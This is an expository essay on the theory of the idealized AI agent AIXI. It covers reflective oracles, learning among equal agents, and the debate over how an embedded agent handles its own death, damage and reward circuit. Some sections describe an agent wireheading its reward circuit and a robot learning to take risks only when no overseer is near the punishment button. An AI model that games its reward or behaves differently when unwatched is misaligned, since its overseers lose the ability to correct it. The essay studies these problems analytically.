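AIXItl is computable, so it could in principle belong to a class of programs that some agent considers. It does not belong to the class that it considers itself. Take l = 10 and t = 100, so that each program is at most ten bits long and runs for at most 100 steps per cycle. AIXItl has to run about 2^10 of these programs, which takes roughly

$$2^{10}\times100=102{,}400$$

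steps per cycle. A program that tried to simulate AIXItl would therefore need about a thousand times as many steps as it is allowed.

Raising the time limit t does not help. With t at 102,400, the programs would have time to simulate the old AIXItl, though its code would hardly fit into ten bits. But the new AIXItl would need 2^10 × 102,400, or about 105 million, steps. Whatever the value of t, AIXItl needs about 2^l times as many steps as each of its programs is allowed, and a larger l increases that ratio.

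These figures rule out a full simulation but not a shortcut. In each cycle AIXItl takes its action from a single program in its pool. If it selects the same program cycle after cycle, another program could predict AIXItl's actions by running just that one, within the time limit. The shortcut fails when a new situation leads AIXItl to select a different program, because finding out which one requires comparing them all. So AIXItl's programs might predict a twin quite well in familiar games, but this isn't guaranteed.

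### What binds people and what is special to AIXI

If you tell a friend that you will raise the opposite hand to the one she predicts, her prediction will be wrong, however intelligent she is. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor point out that the same could be done to any real predictor. The diagonal argument therefore applies to people as much as to AIXI.

Like AIXI, people can't predict themselves perfectly, because they can't run a complete simulation of their own brains, at least not at full speed and with capacity to spare. The economist Ken Binmore made a similar point about two machines that know each other's design and play a game. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes his conclusion that a machine could predict its opponent perfectly, but not while also taking part in the game.

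Unlike a person, AIXI has to be more powerful than every world it considers. If the real world contains another AIXI, the true hypothesis starts with zero weight, and no evidence can raise it. AIXI may still have a rough computable model of the other agent, but Hutter's error bound no longer guarantees that its predictions will become accurate. People have always lived among their equals, and a person can hold a partial belief such as "she is about as clever as I am and wants the same thing" without a program that works out all her moves.

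This suggests that a repair could remove the requirement that the agent be computationally more powerful than everything it reasons about. No repair can make a predictor right about an environment that reads its definite forecast and does the opposite.

### What a reflective oracle answers

*Reflective Oracles* achieves this by letting the programs flip coins, so their output may be random, and consult a device called a reflective oracle. A query consists of a program M and a number p between 0 and 1. The oracle's answer indicates, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. M itself may consult the same oracle. If M always stops and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are as follows.

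| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Yes |
| Less than p | No |
| Exactly p | Either, possibly at random |

The approach in the last row removes the paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

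If 1 − q were greater than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then q would be 1 and 1 − q would be 0, which is not greater than 1/2. If 1 − q were less than 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no. Then q would be 0 and 1 − q would be 1, which is not less than 1/2. So q must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and the rules let the oracle answer at random in that case. An oracle that always gave the same answer to the same query could not satisfy the rules.

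The oracle has more freedom with programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle must answer yes if p is below 0.5 and no if p is above 0.7. In between, it may assign the missing 0.2 to either output. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later proved that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle.

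### Matching pennies

Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Suppose both are deterministic programs that know each other's code and can predict each other. If the first is going to play heads, the second predicts this and plays tails. But the first predicts that and also plays tails, which contradicts the assumption that it would play heads. Assuming that it will play tails leads to the same kind of contradiction. If each program tries to predict the other's choice by running the other's code, neither ever finishes.

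With a reflective oracle, each player needs only one query. Let a be the probability that the first player chooses heads, and b the probability that the second does. The first player asks whether b is greater than 1/2 and plays heads if the answer is yes. The second asks whether a is greater than 1/2 and plays tails if the answer is yes.

Suppose a is greater than 1/2. The second player then always plays tails, so b is 0. The first player learns that b is not greater than 1/2 and always plays tails, so a is 0, which contradicts the assumption. If a is less than 1/2, the same steps lead to a = 1, another contradiction. So a must be 1/2. By the same reasoning, b must be 1/2, and each player wins half the time.

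Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. They usually obtain it by letting players randomise. Here the oracle supplies the randomness, and the players only ask it a question and act on the answer. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it.

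### Why such an oracle exists

Stating the rules does not guarantee that an oracle satisfying them exists. For the program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer, a graph shows that one does. The horizontal axis is q, the probability that the oracle answers yes, and the vertical axis is the value of q that the rules then require. The required value is 1 to the left of 1/2 and 0 to the right. At exactly 1/2 any value is allowed, so a vertical line joins the two levels. An oracle is acceptable if the required value equals the actual one, which happens where the graph meets the diagonal from corner to corner. The diagonal crosses the vertical line at its midpoint, so an oracle that answers yes with probability 1/2 is acceptable. If the oracle were not allowed to randomise, the graph would have a gap where the diagonal crosses, and no oracle would be acceptable.

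The general proof does the same for infinitely many queries at once. It takes any table of all the oracle's answer probabilities and all the programs' output probabilities, and identifies the tables that the rules allow in response. A fixed-point theorem, related to those used to prove that Nash equilibria exist, guarantees that some table is an allowed response to itself, and that table describes a reflective oracle.

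This proof does not show how to find the table, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a program that does. The program goes through a numbered list of all possible queries. At stage k it has a provisional table of answers to the first k queries, rounded to multiples of 1/2^k. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps, takes the oracle's answers from the table, and checks whether the results break any rule. If they do not, it adds another query and refines the rounding. If no extension works, it goes back and changes an earlier entry.

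Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program returns to it only finitely many times. Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one path through the tables never fails. The entries therefore settle, and in the limit they form a reflective oracle. This oracle is limit-computable, but nobody can tell when an entry has reached its final value, as with the guess about whether a program stops.

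This result also explains why a reflective oracle cannot be a halting oracle. If a program could use the oracle to decide which programs halt, it could also calculate the oracle's answer probabilities and then do the opposite with certainty, which would bring back the paradox without a tie to resolve it.

### Reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI takes every program with access to the oracle as a hypothesis. If a program may run forever, the agent uses the oracle to turn it into one that always gives a probability. It queries the oracle about whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, halving the range each time. The agent then learns and plans as AIXI does.

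The difference is that the agent's mixture of hypotheses is now something that a program with the oracle can produce, so the mixture belongs to the class. The same is true of the best action. Suppose that the left button is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.7-0.4+1}{2}=0.65$$

and asks whether this is greater than 1/2. The answer is yes, so it presses the left button. If the two values were equal, the result would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle would choose. This gets round the ties that stop ordinary AIXI from being limit computable.

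The diagonal environment from the start of the section is now one of the hypotheses. It queries the oracle to find which bit the reflective predictor assigns the lower probability, and outputs that bit. The only consistent forecast is 1/2, and at 1/2 the environment's bits are fair coin flips. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor state a theorem that the predictor's forecasts converge to the true probabilities in every environment that a program with the oracle can produce, including this one. Because the true probability here is 1/2, the predictor still cannot determine which bit comes next.

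### The grain of truth

A learner has a grain of truth if it gives non-zero probability to what is really the case, including other agents like itself. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game will learn to predict one another, and their play will come close to a Nash equilibrium, if each responds optimally to their beliefs and gives positive probability to the strategies the others really follow. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses of players whose beliefs are a probability distribution over that class.

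Small classes of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. One example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defect for ever. If a player thinks that his opponent uses one of these strategies, his own best strategy is also in the class. But if tit for tat is added, the best response may fall outside it. According to Leike and colleagues, this is typical, because a learner that plays the best response usually needs to be more powerful than the strategies it learns about.

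Their solution is the class of environments that reflective AIXI uses. It contains every computable environment, as well as environments that include other agents learning over the same class. Each of these agents therefore has a grain of truth about the others, even though none is more powerful than the rest.

Earlier theorems seemed to show that no large class could do this. One, by the economist John Nachbar, assumes among other things that a class with a randomising strategy also contains a deterministic one that only picks actions the randomising strategy has a fair chance of picking. The new class does not meet this condition, because it includes a strategy that goes through the list of all programs, one per round, and does the opposite of what the oracle reports for that round's program. This strategy is certain to act differently from each deterministic program on the list in at least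 one round. The diagonal construction that keeps AIXI out of its own class here helps to put the new class outside the theorem's scope.

Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor extended the work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They report that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper constructs the class of strategies explicitly and proves the result for known repeated games. It also drops the earlier claim that players must know that the others learn in the same way.

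If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. One repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds but could win them all by always playing heads. The second could win them all by playing tails, tails, heads, the opposite of the first agent's pattern. Neither changes its play, because each began with a strong belief that any change would mean no further reward, and never tests this belief.

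A method called Thompson sampling avoids the trap. From time to time the agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. This makes the agent try things it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that agents using this method come ever closer to a Nash equilibrium in any computable multiplayer game, even if they start without knowing the game or that the other players exist.

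### The single game against a copy

Suppose reflective AIXI is about to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and has learned that its opponent is another reflective AIXI. It can now describe the opponent exactly. None of the papers works this case out, but what the agent will do follows from how it chooses. It compares the results of outputting "cooperate" and "defect" while holding everything else in the world fixed, including the opponent's move.

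Let c be the probability that the copy cooperates, and divide the usual payoffs by 5 to fit the scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating is then worth 3c/5 and defecting (1 + 4c)/5. The agent asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3c}{5}-\frac{1+4c}{5}+1\right)=\frac{4-c}{10}$$

This lies between 0.3 and 0.4 for every possible c, so it never exceeds 1/2. The oracle therefore has to answer no, and the agent and its copy both defect. Each gets 1 on the original scale. There is no tie, so the oracle's freedom to randomise makes no difference.

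If the agent instead assumes that its own output and the copy's move always change together, cooperating is worth 3/5 and defecting 1/5. The program then outputs 1 with probability 0.7, and the agent cooperates. Since the oracle follows the same rules in both calculations and the agent knows the same facts about its opponent, the outcome depends on whether the agent treats the copy's move as fixed while it considers its own.

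More accurate knowledge can even lower an agent's reward here. An ordinary AIXI that wrongly believes its opponent copies its moves will cooperate with its twin and get 3, while a reflective AIXI that has learned the truth gets 1. In a long series of games, knowing the truth need not reduce reward as much, because continued cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium if both players expect a defection to end it.

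The repair therefore separates two abilities that Yudkowsky's game tests together, representing an equal and cooperating with it. AIXI could not represent an equal because its hypothesis class was too narrow. A wider class removes this limitation without changing how the agent weighs evidence or maximises reward, which counts against the view that representing oneself requires a different kind of ability from prediction and planning. The wider class does not make the agent cooperate, though, and that part of the dispute belongs to decision theory.

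Someone who believes self-modelling is a separate ability could object that the repair only moves that ability into the oracle. This is partly right, because when several agents reason about one another, more than one set of beliefs may be consistent, and the oracle supplies one of them, so the agents don't have to learn it from experience. But the oracle treats all programs alike and has no special access to the agent that consults it, so it is hardly a faculty of self-knowledge.

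### What the repair assumes

Like AIXI, reflective AIXI has little prospect of running on a real computer, because no ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle and the method for approximating one doesn't show when its answers are reliable. The repair also leaves the agent outside its environment, so nothing there can damage it. The agent can think about a world that contains an equally powerful agent, but its own actions still enter that world as inputs.

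The agents must also share one oracle. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road, and each driver can swerve to his own left or his own right. They pass safely if both choose left or both choose right. One reflective oracle could lead every driver to go left, and another could lead every driver to go right. The drivers pass safely if they consult the same oracle but may crash if they consult different ones, even though each oracle meets all the conditions for being reflective.

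Wyeth and his co-authors find it hard to justify this assumption for people in general, but speculate that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself, such as the variant called Self-AIXI, because it can use one oracle for everything. People have limited computing power, so at some point they must stop thinking about what others think they are thinking. Wyeth and his co-authors suggest that reflective oracles could be one model of how people do this.

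Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor accept that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems which predict one another will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as what a known program will output. A chess player who can't calculate a line to the end has the same kind of uncertainty. The rules already determine how the line turns out, but he still has to judge how likely it is to win.

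## Does the missing self-model make AIXI fail as a machine in the world?

A robot running a close approximation of AIXI would have a processor that could overheat, lose power or break. Critics argue that the robot would not understand this danger and might destroy its own processor out of curiosity. AIXI researchers reply that it could learn to avoid injury without fully understanding itself, as children do. Neither side has proved its claim. The main theorems on the subject concern a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions, and they are only indirectly relevant to the dispute.

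### The anvil argument

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out the criticism in two essays. In the first, someone finds a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, installs it in a robot and rewards it for scientific discoveries. AIXI does so well that its owners let it design its own experiments. It then drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Yudkowsky calls this the anvil problem.

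Bensinger's explanation is that AIXI cannot consider its own death. Each of its hypotheses is a program that supplies percepts, and he assumes these programs run forever. AIXI may correctly predict that the anvil will fill the camera's view, but it then predicts more percepts. The planning half of the formula likewise selects the best action in every later cycle, including those after the anvil has landed.

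Bensinger thinks adding programs that stop would hardly help. A program that reproduces the record so far and then stops needs extra code for stopping, so it starts with less weight than one that carries on, and nothing in AIXI's past favours it. Bensinger compares AIXI to a man whose toaster has burned and cut him in several unlikely ways in one morning. The man will expect more injuries, but he won't conclude that the universe will end if he tries to make toast again.

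A low estimate of the danger is not enough to make AIXI drop the anvil, though. Suppose it earns 0.5 per cycle and has 1,000 cycles left, so that leaving the anvil alone is worth 500. Dropping it either ends all reward, with probability d, or earns a single bonus of 1 for the discovery and changes nothing else. Dropping it is better when

$$501\,(1-d)>500,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d<\tfrac{1}{501}\approx 0.002.$$

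AIXI would leave the anvil alone if it put the risk at one in a hundred, but not if it put it at one in a million. Without the reward for discoveries in Bensinger's story, any risk would be enough to stop it, so the argument depends on AIXI expecting some gain from the experiment.

### Death as missing probability

Under the standard definition, AIXI can consider something like its own death. Its hypotheses include programs that produce percepts for a while and then run forever without producing another. The probabilities it gives to all possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. An assignment like this is called a semimeasure. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) argue that the shortfall is naturally read as AIXI's estimate of its probability of dying. On this reading, if the probabilities add up to 0.97, AIXI estimates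 a 3% chance of dying before the next percept.

Bensinger mentioned the shortfall in a note, along with the usual fix of scaling the probabilities up until they add up to 1. An agent that does this really is certain that it will never die.

Missing probability brings no reward, so AIXI values death as it would value a reward of zero in every remaining cycle. Whether it treats death as bad depends on the other rewards available. Suppose a safe plan gives a reward of 0.5 in each of ten cycles, or 5 in total. A risky plan gives 0.6 per cycle but has a 20% chance of killing the agent at the start, so its expected total is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8. AIXI chooses the safe plan. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, the safe plan is worth −5 and the risky one 0.8 × (−4), or −3.2, so AIXI chooses the risky plan. Subtracting the same amount from every reward would never change the choices of an agent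 that could not die. Training AIXI mainly with negative rewards would therefore give it a reason to seek death.

AIXI may still greatly underestimate its probability of dying when it is in danger. One of three unnamed AIXI specialists who commented on Bensinger's essays put the initial probability of dying at cycle t at about 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs t. This probability depends only on t, not on whether an anvil is about to fall, so any useful knowledge of danger has to come from experience. The specialist thought suitable experience could bring the estimate arbitrarily close to 1, but said this deserved a formal proof or disproof.

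### Can AIXI learn the danger in time?

Another specialist thought it made no practical difference whether AIXI could represent the end of its percepts. For an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to seeing black forever and receiving the worst possible reward, and AIXI has hypotheses in which that happens. AIXI may drop an anvil on itself before learning that anvils lead to this outcome, but any learner could make the same mistake, and knowing its own algorithm would not help. The specialist also doubted that any agent could understand itself completely, but had no formal version of this claim.

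AIXI could learn about serious damage from small injuries, as people do from stubbed toes and burned fingers. A reader of the first essay asked why it would start with an anvil when it could start with rocks and eggs, since AIXI is supposed to be exceptionally good at extending patterns. According to the commenter who reported Hutter's view of self-models, Hutter did not expect the anvil problem to matter in practice.

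Bensinger answered such proposals in his second essay, *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue in which Xia, an invented defender of AIXI, suggests a series of patches. In one, a person watches the robot and reduces its reward whenever it starts to lift an anvil or approaches a cliff. Bensinger has three objections.

- The robot learns to predict what its trainers consider dangerous, which will not include dangers they have failed to foresee.
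- It learns to expect small, brief punishments, so it may still jump off the cliff if it suspects that there is a large reward at the bottom.
- It may notice that punishment comes only when someone's hand is near the button. A good learner would test the cliff edge when nobody is there, and would find that nothing bad happens until it falls.

Xia suggests making the punishments grow steeply towards the edge. Bensinger replies that the expected punishment might have to be about as large as all the reward the robot could still earn, and fear of it might then dominate everything the robot did. Xia thinks this is much closer to what is needed. Bensinger is doubtful, because the plan depends on tricking an excellent predictor into expecting a punishment that would never come.

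Other patches change what AIXI expects after death. Xia suggests starting it in a simulated hell, so that it will expect to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that this false belief might spread and make AIXI avoid harmless things, or that later evidence might remove it. Xia also suggests adding a special symbol for death and allowing only hypotheses in which nothing follows it. AIXI would never have seen the symbol, so it would have no reason to expect it after the anvil rather than at any other time.

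The specialist who equated death with a permanent bad percept thought that training AIXI could work much as it does with children. Adults punish children for approaching danger, sometimes deceive them, and later teach them to do some dangerous things safely. AIXI might be easier to raise than a teenager because it explores no more than is strictly rational, though keeping control of it for a long time could be very hard. The specialist added that a pessimistic version of AIXI might be easier still. A parent commenting under the dialogue wrote that their children would have been maimed or killed long ago by exactly this kind of mistake without precautions and constant supervision.

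Bensinger partly accepted the comparison. He said his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began without a conception of death and later acquired one, so the question was whether it ever would. Another specialist argued that a Solomonoff predictor can change in the same way as children, who begin with a view of the world centred on themselves and gradually find an objective view more useful.

One commenter described a case in which AIXI might learn about death by losing parts of itself. Suppose it runs on several machines in different cities, and the machines share all their data. Whenever one is destroyed, AIXI can no longer see or act in that city. If it got rewards there, it has a reason to protect the remaining machines, and it could predict that losing the last one would leave it unable to see or act anywhere. Another reader objected that AIXI would learn only that destroying a certain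 building makes New York look black. But that may be enough for AIXI to protect the building, if it gets less reward when New York looks black.

### Damage to memory and calculation

Death is the extreme case of a more general problem, since a blow might instead leave the robot running with damaged memory or a processor that makes mistakes. Xia proposes to deal with this by moving a scanner over the machine's transistors and reporting their states to AIXI as zeros and ones. Trainers could also make small, safe changes, such as attaching a magnet to a fuse and letting AIXI see its right arm slow down. AIXI would eventually have an accurate model of its own hardware under this proposal.

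Bensinger objects that even if AIXI can predict the scanner's output, its formula still assumes that every future action will result from a correct calculation on an undamaged memory. AIXI could know everything about the circuits that store its memories and still plan as if nothing that happened to them could affect its decisions.

The specialist answered that the hypothesis class already includes such damage in a different form. Suppose that after cycle 718 a fault makes the robot stretch out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. AIXI can treat this as a fact about the environment, which from then on responds to the choice of the left arm as if it were the right. AIXI can treat any damage this way if its effect on the robot's actions is computable.

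Suppose the robot has learned which of ten buttons opens a safe containing a reward of 10. Before it presses one, it can collect a reward of 1 that lies beside a powerful magnet. The magnet would scramble its memory, so the robot would then press a button at random. Skipping the extra reward is worth 10, while collecting it is worth 1 plus a tenth of 10, or 2. An AIXI that assumes it will still calculate correctly afterwards expects 1 plus 10, or 11, and goes to the magnet.

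Now add the hypothesis that after a visit to the magnet, the environment ignores the chosen button and presses a random one. It's false as a description of the machine, because the choosing itself has failed, but it predicts the right percepts and rewards. If AIXI gives it a probability of m, a visit to the magnet is worth

$$1+10(1-m)+m=11-9m,$$

which is less than 10 when m is more than 1/9. AIXI would then avoid the magnet without having any idea that its thoughts take place in the machine.

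Bensinger is therefore wrong if he means that AIXI cannot represent the consequences of such damage. His better point is that AIXI may have no good way to reach a high enough m. A machine can't remember a magnet wiping its memory, so it has to infer the danger from milder cases. A person can infer it from the single fact that magnets scramble computers like this one. For AIXI, the hypothesis that magnets scramble computers is separate from the hypothesis that a magnet would change what its own actions do, and evidence for the first need not make the second more probable.

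### The reward circuit

Bensinger's remaining criticism is about AIXI's preferences. If AIXItl could inspect its own hardware, it would discover that the state of one circuit predicts its reward perfectly. It would then try to control that circuit directly, regardless of what its designers had meant to reward. Bensinger calls this preference solipsism, because AIXI values only what comes in through its own inputs. Yudkowsky called it "wireheading", after experiments in which animals worked for electrical stimulation of their brains.

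The specialists did not dispute this, and one of them compared the behaviour to people taking drugs. Bensinger accepts that the behaviour is not a mistake by AIXI's own standard, since the circuit does deliver the reward. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied the problem with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent alter its own inputs. They compared four kinds of agent, and all but the knowledge-seeking one used the box constantly.

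This behaviour is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use AIXI, but it is poor evidence that AIXI lacks a self-model. To seize its reward circuit, a machine has to find the circuit and understand what it does, and a machine that knew this much would also have a reason to protect the circuit from anvils.

### When others can read or rewrite the program

Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares looked for a game in which AIXItl would fail because it is part of the world. He used Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a small computer whose contents other robots can inspect. A robot called Rob holds cargo worth $1, and another, Omega, holds cargo worth $100. Omega will give up its cargo only if the first eight registers of Rob's computer contain a simple program that is certain to drop Rob's cargo at the next step.

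AIXItl can run on Rob's computer, but it controls only the register that holds its chosen action. The other registers hold AIXItl itself, and it cannot replace their contents with the program that Omega wants to see. It therefore never gets the $100, however often the game is repeated, while a short program that Soares wrote for the purpose gets it every time.

His other game is closer to real life. Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation, which would heat his processor. Omega measures the temperature and defects whenever Rob is hot, which leaves each of them with 1. AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs in every cycle, so it is always hot. Over 100 rounds it earns 100, while a program that simply cooperates earns 200.

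One reader blamed the failure on how Soares had connected AIXItl to the robot, since no program, however intelligent, can do well if its outputs do not include the necessary action. The same reader added that people cannot turn their brains into a fixed list of commands or stop them giving off heat either. Someone else suggested that a person could at least deal with the heat by sitting in a bath of ice water. Soares's reply to the comparison with humans was that a human weakness is no reason to accept the same weakness in an ideal.

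Soares said that if AIXItl's output went to its own program registers instead, the result would stop being AIXItl after the first step, so Hutter's guarantees would no longer apply. A reader added that it would probably overwrite itself with something useless. To avoid this, another reader proposed that the robot save a copy of AIXItl, run whatever temporary program AIXItl had written, and then restore the copy. AIXItl could then rewrite the robot's code and still be AIXItl afterwards, although it would not know that the robot was running AIXItl.

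Soares's games show that Hutter's guarantee for AIXItl does not carry over to a machine that others can inspect. They are weaker evidence about reflectivity, because the programs that beat AIXItl have no self-model, and one of them only cooperates. They win because they occupy the right registers or use little power, so these results do not meet the condition that removing a self-model should remove the advantage. Soares expected that an ideal self-modifying agent would work out what Omega wanted and rewrite itself to match, but he had no such agent to test.

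Orseau and Ring went further by placing the agent inside the environment's calculation. Wyeth and Hutter report that Orseau and Ring proposed several degrees of embedding. In the most extreme, the agent is only a collection of bits on the environment's tape, so the environment can read, change or erase any part of it, including its code and memory. The anvil, magnet and Omega problems all arise naturally in this model. But the model assumes so little about what an agent is that Wyeth and Hutter doubt whether it is a useful theory of intelligence.

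### Wyeth's defence

Cole Wyeth, who works on AIXI theory at the University of Waterloo, later replied to nearly all the common criticisms of AIXI. He pointed out that nobody had argued the anvil problem very rigorously. We cannot assume that AIXI would learn to protect itself, but this does not prove that it would destroy itself. An approximation of AIXI would form many accurate beliefs about its hardware, and might conclude that the hardware was working to maximise the same reward as the agent. It would then have a reason to defend the hardware, whether or not it regarded the hardware as itself.

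Wyeth also proposed a small extension that could let an approximation of AIXI learn about its own faults. The machine records what its motors actually did. Later, after more computing time, it works out what the best actions would have been and compares them with the record. If it finds that it acted badly whenever its processor was hot, it can learn that heat makes its actions worse and predict that more heat would make them worse still. This would supply evidence for hypotheses like the one about the magnet, as long as the damage leaves the record intact.

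The method works better for damage than for improvement. A commenter pointed out that an approximation can predict roughly what it would do with less computing power, but not what it would do if it were ten times as intelligent and then improved itself again. Wyeth agreed that increases in intelligence may be harder to understand than decreases. He also broadly accepted Bensinger's criticism that AIXI would never improve itself, but thought it missed the purpose of the model, since an already optimal agent has nothing to improve.

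He argued that the philosophical gap may not matter much. People survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate, and evolution protected them with pain. He also did not know of any other major approach to AI that had solved the problem. His argument is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine must understand its own embodiment before it can be competent, but it does not show whether a machine with that understanding would do better.

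Wyeth originally presented his essay as a rebuttal of almost all criticisms of AIXI. He later called that a drastic overstatement and said that many of the criticisms were roughly correct but not formal enough.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

In the paper on embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter tried to supply the missing mathematics. They study the most direct way to make AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world, which they call joint AIXI. Ordinary AIXI's hypotheses take actions as inputs. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the entire history, actions and percepts alike, so that each hypothesis has to predict both. If h is the history so far, the probability of a percept e after an action a is

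$$\frac{\xi(h\,a\,e)}{\xi(h\,a)}.$$

Because the action appears in the denominator, hypotheses that predicted it gain weight. Joint AIXI therefore treats an action it is considering as evidence about the world, including the state of its own machinery. Suppose a robot's cooling system is equally likely to be working or broken. Running a task gives a reward of 1 if the cooling works and 0 if it is broken, while resting always gives 0.6. According to the robot's hypotheses, it runs the task 90% of the time when the cooling works and 10% of the time when it is broken. Ordinary AIXI calculates an expected reward of 0.5 for running, so it rests. Joint AIXI takes running as evidence that the cooling works, which raises that probability to 0.9. Its expected reward for running is then 0.9, so it runs the task.

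Here the evidence is misleading. If joint AIXI's rule makes it run the task whatever the state of the cooling, running is no evidence about the cooling, and it earns 0.5 on average. An agent can do worse when it includes itself in its picture of the world, because its hypotheses about its own behaviour are wrong.

These hypotheses are probably wrong in some way, because no program can compute what such an agent will do. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They test it in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the last action. Ordinary AIXI has a short program for this environment with a fixed weight, so the total probability it gives to the correct percepts never falls below that weight.

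Joint AIXI can fail. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane to prove that, for some sequences of actions, its probability for the correct percept keeps falling below a fixed level less than 1. A person would see the pattern in these cases almost at once. If the fixed level were 0.9, the probability of the whole sequence of correct percepts would be below 1% after 44 such drops and would continue towards zero.

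Scaling the probabilities to add up to 1 removes this failure. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the scaled version eventually predicts any deterministic environment correctly, whatever the actions, if the history never ends. They do not know whether this extends to environments that involve chance, but think it unlikely.

In the copying environment, the correct percept's probability approaches 1 after scaling, so the unscaled version must give little weight to the wrong percept. The missing probability must belong to programs that produce no further output. If we read it as the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues do, joint AIXI has learned the rule but keeps expecting to die. Scaling removes this expectation by assuming that the agent cannot die, which is the assumption Bensinger objected to.

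The harmful sequences of actions in the failure theorem are not computable, and joint AIXI may never choose one of them, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI, whose hypotheses can describe agents like itself, a neat solution to the problems in their paper, but they say it is unclear how it would treat repeated self-improvement.

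Only one charge against AIXI as a physical machine has become a theorem, namely that predicting actions and percepts together can prevent an agent from learning something obvious. Wyeth and Hutter prove nothing about anvils, reward circuits or self-improvement. A general theorem about the anvil would need further assumptions, because the choice of universal machine could make AIXI believe from the start either that touching an anvil leads to ruin or that leaving it alone does.

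## What changes when an agent predicts its own actions?

AIXI assumes it will take the best action in every future situation, and it plans by working out what those actions are. Self-AIXI, a variant from 2023, instead predicts its future actions from its past ones. Its expected reward cannot exceed AIXI's, but approaches it under certain conditions. A design from 2025 uses one set of hypotheses for both the agent and its surroundings, so the agent can learn about similar agents from its own choice. Two copies of that agent can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each treats its choice as evidence of what the other will do. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should reason that way.

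### How Self-AIXI chooses

An agent that relies entirely on planning wastes effort because it has to search through its possible futures again after every percept. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, saves some of this work by training a neural network to predict which move its look-ahead search will recommend, so that later searches start from better guesses. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes such programs as predicting their own improvements, and presents Self-AIXI as an idealized version of them.

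Self-AIXI keeps AIXI's weighted mixture of environments, ξ, and adds a weighted mixture of policies that it might itself be running, ζ. The probability it gives to its own next action a is

$$\zeta(a\mid h)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid h)$$

Here h is the history and ω(π | h) is the current weight of policy π. The weight rises when π predicts the agent's actions well. If one policy gave the latest action a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the first policy's weight triples relative to the other's. The agent then takes the action

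$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where Q is the reward it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards acts as ζ forecasts, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI's formula has a maximum for every remaining cycle, while this one has only one.

An agent that follows a one-line rule can still have reason to be unsure of its own policy. The rule determines an action only after the agent has calculated Q, and the agent has not yet done this for situations it may meet later.

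### A two-step example

Suppose a game has two steps. The agent first enters the left or right room, then presses a green or red button. In the left room, pressing green gives a reward of 0.7 and pressing red gives 0.5. In the right room, green gives 1 and red gives 0. The agent knows all this and tries to get as much reward as possible from the current game.

AIXI works backwards. It would press green in either room, which makes the right room worth 1 and the left room worth 0.7, so it goes right.

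Self-AIXI has to predict which button it will press. Suppose it considers only two policies, a careful one that always presses the better button and a careless one that presses at random, and that its choice of room is no evidence for either. If the careful policy has a weight of 0.2, the agent expects to press green with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × ½, or 0.6. The right room is then worth 0.6 and the left room is worth 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.62, so it goes left. Once there, it has no later actions to predict, so it compares 0.7 with 0.5 and presses green. It earns 0.3 less than AIXI because it underestimated how likely it was to press green in the right room.

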